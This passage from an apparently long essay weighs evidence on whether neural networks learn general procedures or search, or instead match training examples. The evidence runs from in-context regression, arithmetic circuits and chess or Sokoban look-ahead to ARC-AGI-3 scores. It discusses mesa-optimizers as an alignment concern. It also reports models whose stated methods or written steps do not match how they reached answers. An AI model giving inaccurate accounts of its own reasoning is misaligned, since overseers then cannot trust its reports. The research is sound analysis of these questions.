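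The dependence on dimension is also evidence against storage. The turning point rose only to about 2¹⁵ tasks in 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ in 32, whereas the number of stored tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. With about a million training tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression in all three cases, while the stored-task strategy fell further behind as the dimension rose.

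This is close to what the compression argument predicts. Specifying 32,768 tasks in eight dimensions takes 262,144 numbers, while ridge regression needs only the noise level. The toy model by Hubinger and colleagues has a similar threshold in the number of instances. In the experiments, weight decay lowered the threshold, and extra depth or width raised it in small networks. One would expect this if penalising large weights and limiting capacity both favour the general method. But the experiments didn't measure description length, and some other preference for simple functions could produce the same pattern.

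When small networks were trained on too few tasks to pass the threshold, their predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away towards the stored tasks, which is the opposite of the order in modular addition. So networks don't always memorize before they generalize, and a network that ends up with stored answers may have used a more general method earlier in training.

The test tasks in these experiments were new only in that their weights had not appeared in training. The weights came from the same normal distribution as in training, and all the tasks were linear. Zhao notes that, more generally, the distribution of training tasks shapes the algorithm a network learns in context. A network that has learned ridge regression may be no use on a prompt where the answers depend on the square of the input.

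### Could the prompt kernel still be fixed?

Success on new tasks rules out retrieval of stored tasks, but it doesn't rule out every fixed comparison of prompts. Suppose a linear attention layer first computes h = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and then predicts h · (Mq), where M is a square table of numbers. If M starts at zero and training adjusts nothing else, the layer is exactly a kernel machine over whole prompts, with the fixed kernel

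K(P, P′) = (h · h′)(q · q′)

In eight dimensions, training has to find only 64 numbers. If M becomes η times the identity matrix, the layer performs one gradient step on any prompt, including prompts for new tasks. Both kinds of kernel comparison then happen at the same time. As with transformers on template tasks, the architecture supplies most of the procedure, because h already combines the examples in the right way.

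This simple layer can't explain the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained, which either relied on stored tasks or performed ridge regression, depending on the number of tasks. The layer's 64 adjustable numbers are too few to store thousands of tasks, and its single gradient step is not ridge regression. The experiment didn't track the networks' tangent kernels, so a richer fixed kernel could in principle produce both behaviors, but the more natural reading is that training built a procedure for fitting the examples. As Zhao puts it, a network that performs ridge regression in context uses its activations to compute an estimator from the data, which is more than applying one fixed linear predictor.

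Yet that procedure is itself a kernel machine over the examples in the prompt. A network that is not a fixed kernel machine over its training data can therefore still contain nothing more worrying than regression. The compression argument is right in this case that training on varied tasks produces a general method, but the method involves no search over plans and no goal in the world.

### Kernel regression in language models

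Nobody designed ordinary language models to do regression, so the evidence there is less direct. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that language models answer by averaging the labels in the prompt:

ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ K(q, xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(q, xᵢ)

They prove that ideal Bayesian prediction approaches this form as the number of examples grows, up to an error that depends on how much the task's text differs from the pretraining text. The proof assumes a simplified model of language in which hidden states generate the text.

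Dividing by the total similarity makes this different from the kernel machines above, because the weight on each label now depends on the query. In the gradient-descent example, the inputs labeled 2 and −1 are equally similar to (1, 1), so the prediction there is 0.5 instead of 1. At (100, 100) it is still 0.5. If the similarities are positive, the prediction always stays within the range of the labels. This would be a handicap in linear regression, but not when the task is to choose between "positive" and "negative".

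Han and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. For each head, they took the largest attention score within each example as the similarity, then averaged the labels using these scores as weights. On a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, the best head reproduced the model's answers 89% of the time according to their text and 86% according to their table. On five other tasks, the best head for each task reproduced between 63% and 84% of the answers. Picking the best of 448 heads after seeing the results makes the evidence for the theory look somewhat stronger than it is, and random guessing would already match about half the answers on a two-way choice.

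The successful heads are in the middle of the model, after many layers have processed the text. They tend to give more weight to examples that would lead the model to predict similar next words, though the correlation is modest. So if GPT-J does compare examples, its measure of similarity comes from features it learned in training.

Han and colleagues acknowledge two findings that their theory can't explain. Changing the order of the examples can change a model's answer, but an average is the same in any order. Models also often perform surprisingly well when the labels in the prompt are random, though a method that averages those labels should do badly.

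The critical review of the gradient-descent work suggests that much in-context learning in language models is closer to choosing among stored tasks than to fitting new data. For example, a prompt might list the capitals of France, England and Spain and then ask for the capital of Germany. The model has already learned in training that the answer is Berlin, and the examples mainly indicate which kind of question to answer. Regression prompts, by contrast, contain all the information about the task. If the review is right, this would also help explain why wrong labels do little harm in language models.

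The same review examines a paper in which Dai and colleagues claim that GPT learns in context by gradient descent. They rewrite a linear attention layer so that one part of the formula looks like a gradient update. But any weighted sum of this kind can be described that way, whatever the layer computes. The claim is informative only if the terms in the sum correspond to a model's errors on the examples, as yᵢ does in the first step from zero.

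More recent work hasn't closed the gap between small models and large ones. *Learning without training* (2025) observes that research on gradient descent in standard transformers has mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs, while people use language models with many other kinds of prompt. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studies prompts that contain earlier, scored outputs. It proves that attention can combine these outputs much like REINFORCE, a training method that makes each output more likely in proportion to its reward. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, attention correlated strongly with the scores, and the answers shifted towards the high-scoring examples. This supports the view that models weigh the examples in a prompt, but many algorithms would produce such a correlation.

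### Is it an optimizer?

These results interested alignment researchers because Hubinger and colleagues had warned about mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that are themselves optimizers. Here, a trained network seemed to be running gradient descent, an optimization algorithm. In the forum discussion of von Oswald and colleagues' work, the commenter davidad called it "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

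Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that the network computes one particular function, which happens to be a gradient step on squared error, and can't take the gradient of an arbitrary loss. If that makes the network an optimizer, then every program is one, because we can always invent an objective that the program's behaviour maximizes.

If the loss in the example with two inputs were the absolute error, Σᵢ |w · xᵢ − yᵢ|, the first step from zero would use only the signs of the answers, and the prediction at (1, 1) would be 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 1. To get this prediction from the attention layer, one would have to change what the layer adds up, because there is no separate objective to replace.

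The forum post's author was sympathetic to a definition based on whether one can redirect the search, but wasn't sure where to draw the line. A network might switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or have a single parameter that switches them. It is unclear how much of the circuit one could change before it counted as a different circuit.

One gradient step from zero calculates a single answer without comparing candidates, so it doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. A deep network that improves its fit layer by layer comes closer, since each layer corrects errors left by the one before. But it computes each correction from a formula instead of generating several options and choosing among them, so it isn't learned search in the sense used here. A direct formula can also solve least squares without trial solutions, and agreement between predictions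 can't show which method a network uses.

Some participants thought the label mattered less than the objective. Fitting numbers in a prompt doesn't require considering an output's real-world consequences, and most of the concern about mesa-optimizers is about systems that do consider them. One respondent conceded this but argued that the result still removes the objection that it would never be efficient for training to produce an internal optimization algorithm. That is fair if we accept the broader meaning of optimization, but it leaves open whether training also favours algorithms that choose actions for their consequences.

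The scored prompts that Kaneko and Baldwin study are closer to search, because a model can propose several answers, receive a score for each and use the scored answers to produce better ones. But the prompt supplies the scores, so the network's attention only has to give more weight to the answers with high scores.

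## Algorithms and look-ahead in large trained networks

The transformers in the regression experiments were small, and researchers knew in advance which methods to compare them with. A large language model has trained on much more varied data, as the compression argument requires, but what it computes is far harder to identify. Its test scores show whether it handles inputs unlike its training data, but researchers have worked out how it does so for only a few tasks.

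### Multiplication at unfamiliar sizes

Long multiplication follows the same rule for numbers of any length, so a model that has learned the rule should cope with longer numbers than it trained on. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that language models of the time did not. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They then fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, which covered most of the possible problems up to a certain size. It became nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it on worked solutions with every intermediate step written out, and when they trained it for much longer, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether it would generalize late, as models do on modular addition.

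Some digits of a product are easy to get right without the full procedure. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 37 × 48 ends in 6, as does 7 × 8 = 56. The first digits of the two numbers are often enough to guess the first digit of the product. The models learned both shortcuts, which explains many of their partly correct answers.

To explain the fully correct answers, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph of small operations and looked for pieces of the graph in the training data. Working out 7 × 49, for example, means computing 7 × 9 = 63, carrying the 6, and computing 7 × 4 + 6 = 34. The problem 57 × 49 contains that whole piece. The pieces of a new problem's calculation had appeared in training much more often when a model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. Dziri and colleagues conclude that transformers mostly match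 pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen.

This is probably the best behavioural evidence for the reply, since it shows similarity-based prediction at the level of sub-calculations. But the evidence is correlational, and Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' activations. The models almost always got early steps right, and their later mistakes came more often from applying a correct operation to a wrong earlier value than from applying a wrong operation. Dziri and colleagues infer that the models had memorized single steps and could not combine them, but a person who knows the method and sometimes slips would make much the same pattern of errors.

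### Which rules extend to longer inputs

Transformers extend some rules to inputs longer than those they were trained on. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) conjecture that this tends to happen when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can easily learn to do.

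Counting, sorting and finding the most common symbol have short programs in RASP-L, and transformers trained on them generalize to longer inputs. The same is true of copying if no symbol repeats. After copying the B in ABCD, the network can find B in the original and output the symbol that follows it. This method fails on ABAC because A is followed by both B and C. Addition and parity have no known short program in RASP-L, and transformers trained on the ordinary forms of these tasks don't generalize to longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to find versions of both tasks on which transformers trained from scratch could generalize to longer inputs.

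The conjecture amounts to a compression argument that measures a description's length in operations the architecture can perform easily. Similarly, a kernel machine is biased toward functions that are simple under its kernel. Addition takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language, but a transformer's layers can't easily run those lines, so a program's length in such a language is not enough to predict what training will find.

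*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) grants that a small transformer might find a short RASP program by chance, but expects a large one with random weights to start as a chaotic mixture of many computations. Training can then strengthen only a computation that already helps a little, so it could fail to find a short program that brings no benefit until it is complete. Hubinger and colleagues raise the same objection to learned search.

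*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes the architecture to apply the same layers repeatedly, for a number of rounds that depends on the problem. The layers have to learn only one round of the procedure, such as processing one more bit of a parity problem. These networks generalized to longer inputs better than the alternatives in the paper. The designers supplied the loop, as in the kernel networks that execute instructions, but here the layers had to learn from the final answers what each round should do.

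People add from the units upwards, but *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers learn the digits of a sum in the reverse order, starting with the leading digit. The pattern persisted when the researchers increased the network from 10 million to 100 million parameters, and when they fine-tuned a language model with a billion. One of their problems, 811 + 856 + 239 + 313 = 2,219, may show why. The last digit requires an exact calculation, but the hundreds digits alone add up to 2,100, which is enough to get the leading 2. A smooth predictor would therefore find the leading digit first too.

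### Arithmetic inside a language model

The most detailed evidence about how language models do arithmetic points to a method between a lookup table and an algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it short problems such as 226 − 68, with all numbers and answers between 0 and 1,000.

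They located the relevant parts of the model by activation patching, which means running the model on one problem, replacing a single component's output with its output on a different problem, and measuring how much the answer changes. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. Hidden units in the second half of the model then produced the answer. For each operation, 200 units in each of 16 layers (3,200 in all) were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

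Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One unit is active on subtraction problems with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. Others respond when the first number is even or lies in a certain range. Each pattern fits many problems, and the correct answer scores highest because several units raise its score at once. For 226 − 68, one unit might raise the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those of answers ending in 8, and a third those of answers below 165. Only 158 fits all three patterns, although no unit does the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and an automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 units to a pattern of this kind.

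To check that the patterns matter, the researchers switched off all the units for one type of pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and less on other problems. In Pythia, another of the models, switching off 25 units per layer, chosen to match a particular problem, brought accuracy close to zero. This held at every stage of training they examined, so the patterns had not replaced some earlier method.

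The result does not fully support either side. About 500,000 sums of two whole numbers have a total of at most 1,000, so 3,200 units are far more compact than a table. But the patterns are tied to particular ranges of numbers and do not guarantee correct answers outside them, so they do not meet the definition of a learned procedure used here. Other researchers have found wave-like features for addition in language models, reminiscent of the trigonometric algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as one component among many.

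Two choices may have shaped the finding. The researchers defined the categories of pattern themselves, so they could have missed a computation that fits no category. The models they studied also receive a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which hides its digits and makes a digit-by-digit algorithm hard to learn. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

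In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found that it follows two paths at once. To add 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the total. The other finds the last digit using what is in effect a small table of digit pairs, in which 6 and 9 give 5. If the estimate puts the total between 91 and 99, the only candidate that ends in 5 is 95.

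The last-digit table has 100 entries, one for each pair of final digits, and each entry applies to every pair of numbers with those endings. The model also used the table in texts that don't mention addition, such as when it had to infer a journal's year from its volume number. A learned procedure requires small, reusable steps, and the table is one. Such a procedure must also give correct answers on inputs unlike the training data, which is doubtful for a method that relies on estimating the size of the total. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the 1, as taught in schools, so a model's description of its method is poor evidence of the method it used.

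### Documents that teach a method

Another way to tell retrieval from procedure is to find which training documents an answer depends on. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated this for two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It used influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if a given document counted for slightly more or less in training. The method compares the model's gradients on the document with its gradients on the answer, correcting for the curvature of the loss. This makes it a close relative of the neural tangent kernel, so the study in effect measures which documents are similar to a question under a learned kernel.

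For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer but often demonstrated a method, in a formula or a piece of code. A document that influenced one mathematical problem tended to influence others of the same type.

So even when we describe a language model's answers in terms of similarity to training examples, two texts can be similar because they use the same method. This would be surprising if the models answered new problems by blending the answers to old ones. However, Ruis and colleagues searched only a 2.5-billion-token sample of the training text, and influence functions are approximations. Their study also doesn't show how the model carries out a method it has learned.

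*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trains transformers first on sequences generated by simple algorithms, then on other tasks. Which algorithmic skills improved depended on the kind of procedural data. The sequences contain no facts about the later tasks, so whatever carries over must be a way of processing sequences.

### Looking ahead in verse, chess and Sokoban

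None of this involves search. Lindsey and colleagues found the nearest thing to it in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, units for possible last words such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". When they activated "green", the line ended in "green". The model therefore wrote the line to fit a last word it already represented. It represented more than one candidate, but the experiment doesn't show that it evaluated complete lines and picked the best.

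Game-playing networks offer a better test, because predictions about later moves in a game can be checked. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In competition, this program combines a network with an ordinary search algorithm, but the researchers used only the network, which picks a move in a single pass. They selected puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves.

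They had three kinds of evidence. First, they patched the activations at one square of the board at a time. Patching the squares where pieces would land later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of next move. Second, they found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves back to the squares of earlier ones, and removing these heads hurt the network's play. Third, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict the best move two turns ahead. It was right 92% of the time on the selected puzzles.

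A predictor that only compared the current position with stored positions would have no obvious use for the landing squares of future moves. But look-ahead along one line isn't search, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares different lines. They also say that they can't describe the algorithm it uses, and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences of moves. The extent of this look-ahead varies a great deal with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network gets wrong, and argues that its look-ahead can work normally while learned preferences for other moves override the result.

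The case closest to learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network that had learned the game by trial and error. "Model-free" means its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game to plan with nor a planning algorithm.

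Bush and colleagues used probes to read off where the agent would later move and which way it would push each box. They found that these plans formed inside the network over successive steps of computation. Changing the plans directly in the activations changed the agent's behaviour accordingly, so the plans helped determine what it did. At about the point in training when the plans appeared, the agent also began to benefit from extra time to compute before moving, which would not improve a stored response.

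The process strongly resembled a parallel search from both ends, which extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. If that description is right, training produced something very close to learned search, and premise 3 is false for this network. Bush and colleagues call this part of their analysis qualitative, so it is less secure than the interventions. The network's recurrent architecture made learning search easier because it applies the same weights again and again, whereas a feedforward network needs separate weights for each repeated step.

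The chess and Sokoban networks were each trained on a single game with fixed rules and a clear measure of success, where planning helps in almost every position. They show that gradient descent can produce look-ahead and probably search. The rhyming result is only weak evidence that training on ordinary text does the same.

### Written steps as a loop

A transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each word or word fragment it produces. It can go beyond this limit by writing down intermediate results, which are fed back in as input for the next steps. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, depend on this.

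A table of cases can be enough for addition if a loop applies it repeatedly, as in the kernel networks that add binary numbers. Decimal column addition needs 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. With that table, 50 lookups give the sum of any of the roughly 10¹⁰⁰ pairs of 50-digit numbers. A language model that matched each written step to one of these cases could in principle do the same.

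However, the model's input at each step is the whole text so far, not just a pair of digits, and a longer problem produces a text unlike any in training. To treat the step as familiar, the model has to find the two relevant digits and the carry and ignore everything else. Similarity between whole texts doesn't pick these out, so the model needs learned features that do so at any length. Length generalization therefore remains difficult, but the difficulty now lies in learning those features. This may explain why GPT-3 still failed when Dziri and colleagues trained it on written steps.

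Some later systems can multiply numbers longer than those they were trained on. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba, a network that uses a fixed-size memory instead of standard attention, to multiply step by step with external tools. After training on problems whose first number had up to 20 digits, it handled numbers of up to 1,000 digits, the longest tested. When the training limit was 5 or 10 digits, its results on long numbers were less stable but improved with more training. This contradicts any general claim that networks can only imitate multiplication at the lengths they have seen, though the result depends partly on the tools and the format of the steps.

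Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can also teach a method that transfers. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) used it to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply two numbers of equal length. With three or four digits, accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps, and much of the improvement carried over to neighbouring lengths. With five digits, accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps, because a model that gets no answers right earns no reward and training has nothing to strengthen. Training can therefore fail to reach a general method from its starting point, even when the model has the capacity for that method.

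*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) applied the same kind of training to Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines given numbers to reach a target. This task is more interesting for the dispute because solving it generally involves trying out combinations. Models trained on puzzles with three or four numbers also improved on larger ones. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles and about 40% of six-number puzzles in at least one of 32 attempts. Allowing that many attempts makes the model look more capable than it is on a single attempt. If all the five-number puzzles were equally hard, a success rate of under 4% per attempt would be enough to reach 70%. A more telling result is that models learned to solve puzzles of the form A/B + C, and longer ones built from it, even though the researchers had removed that whole family from the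 training data.

A review, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), still lists declining accuracy on longer numbers among the basic weaknesses of language models. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) found that the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters fell as the numbers in a problem grew from three digits to six, even though the model reasoned step by step. When the model instead wrote a short program in the language Lean for the computer to run, its accuracy stayed roughly level. Because the program did the arithmetic, the remaining mistakes came mostly from programs that ran properly but calculated the wrong thing. These results concern fairly small models and may not hold for the largest ones.

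Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, then the chance of a flawless run shrinks exponentially. With an error rate of 1%, it is 37% after 100 steps. But their formula for repeated steps also contains a chance c of recovering from an earlier mistake, and with recovery the limit on accuracy levels off at

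c / (c + ε)

Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny because a model would have to reach the right value by luck, but a reasoning model can do better by rereading its work. If it caught and repaired a mistake with probability 9% at each step, the limit would be 0.09/0.10, or 90%, however long the problem. The argument is therefore much weaker for models that check their work, though it is sound for those that never do.

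A model's written steps form a loop only if its answer depends on them, and sometimes it doesn't. When the fine-tuned GPT-3 correctly multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of its worked solutions contained at least one error. It must have reached most of those answers partly by some means other than the written steps. A reader commenting under Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* noticed a similarity between the rhyming result and a mathematical example, in which Claude settled on the final number first and then produced steps that led to it.

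### Unfamiliar games

The most direct current test of behaviour on unfamiliar problems is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out by playing what the actions do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games without having seen them before. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on comparable terms, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

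The score measures how few actions a system needs compared with people. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, so a system that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that matched human efficiency on the first of five levels in every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. The early models' score of 0.50% therefore means that they achieved almost nothing, not that they solved one game in 200.

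The scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries over only the notes that the model saves from one turn to the next. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports outside criticism that the record depends on such tailoring. That criticism is fair for the 99.9%, but the 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider.

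Much of the difference between harnesses comes from the loop that feeds a model's output back to it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games when the harness deleted its reasoning after every action, so that it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. With the same weights, it scored 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and a summary of what came before. A kernel description of the network would be identical in both cases, because what changed was how much of its own output the network could use.

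For the same reason, a low score can't show that a network lacks a procedure. A high score can't show that it has one either, because the network may have trained on similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that recent models did well on the two earlier versions of its benchmark partly because developers, intentionally or not, had trained them on a dense sample of such tasks. A model can repeatedly generate new tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, until most test tasks are close to something in its training data. This is the direct fit that Hasson and colleagues describe. As evidence of such training, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the benchmark's standard colour numbering in its reasoning although nobody had told it what the numbering was.

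ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder to score well by training on similar games. Its private games deliberately differ from the public ones, and its designers rejected a new game if one program could solve both it and an existing game in less than half the combined length of two separate programs. This is a compression test for whether two games share a procedure. Still, a developer could train on a large number of invented games, and no one could tell from the score.

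With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying everything. Its notes recorded objects, coordinates, rules and plans in a compact notation it made up during play. The notes look like a model of the game, but they are only behavioural evidence, and Claude's account of how it adds shows that a model's description of its method can be wrong. One could test whether Astra relies on its notes by changing a rule in them and watching its next moves.

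When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including simulators, planners and search algorithms. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and it checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. The search is visible in these programs, whether or not anything similar happens inside the network that wrote them.
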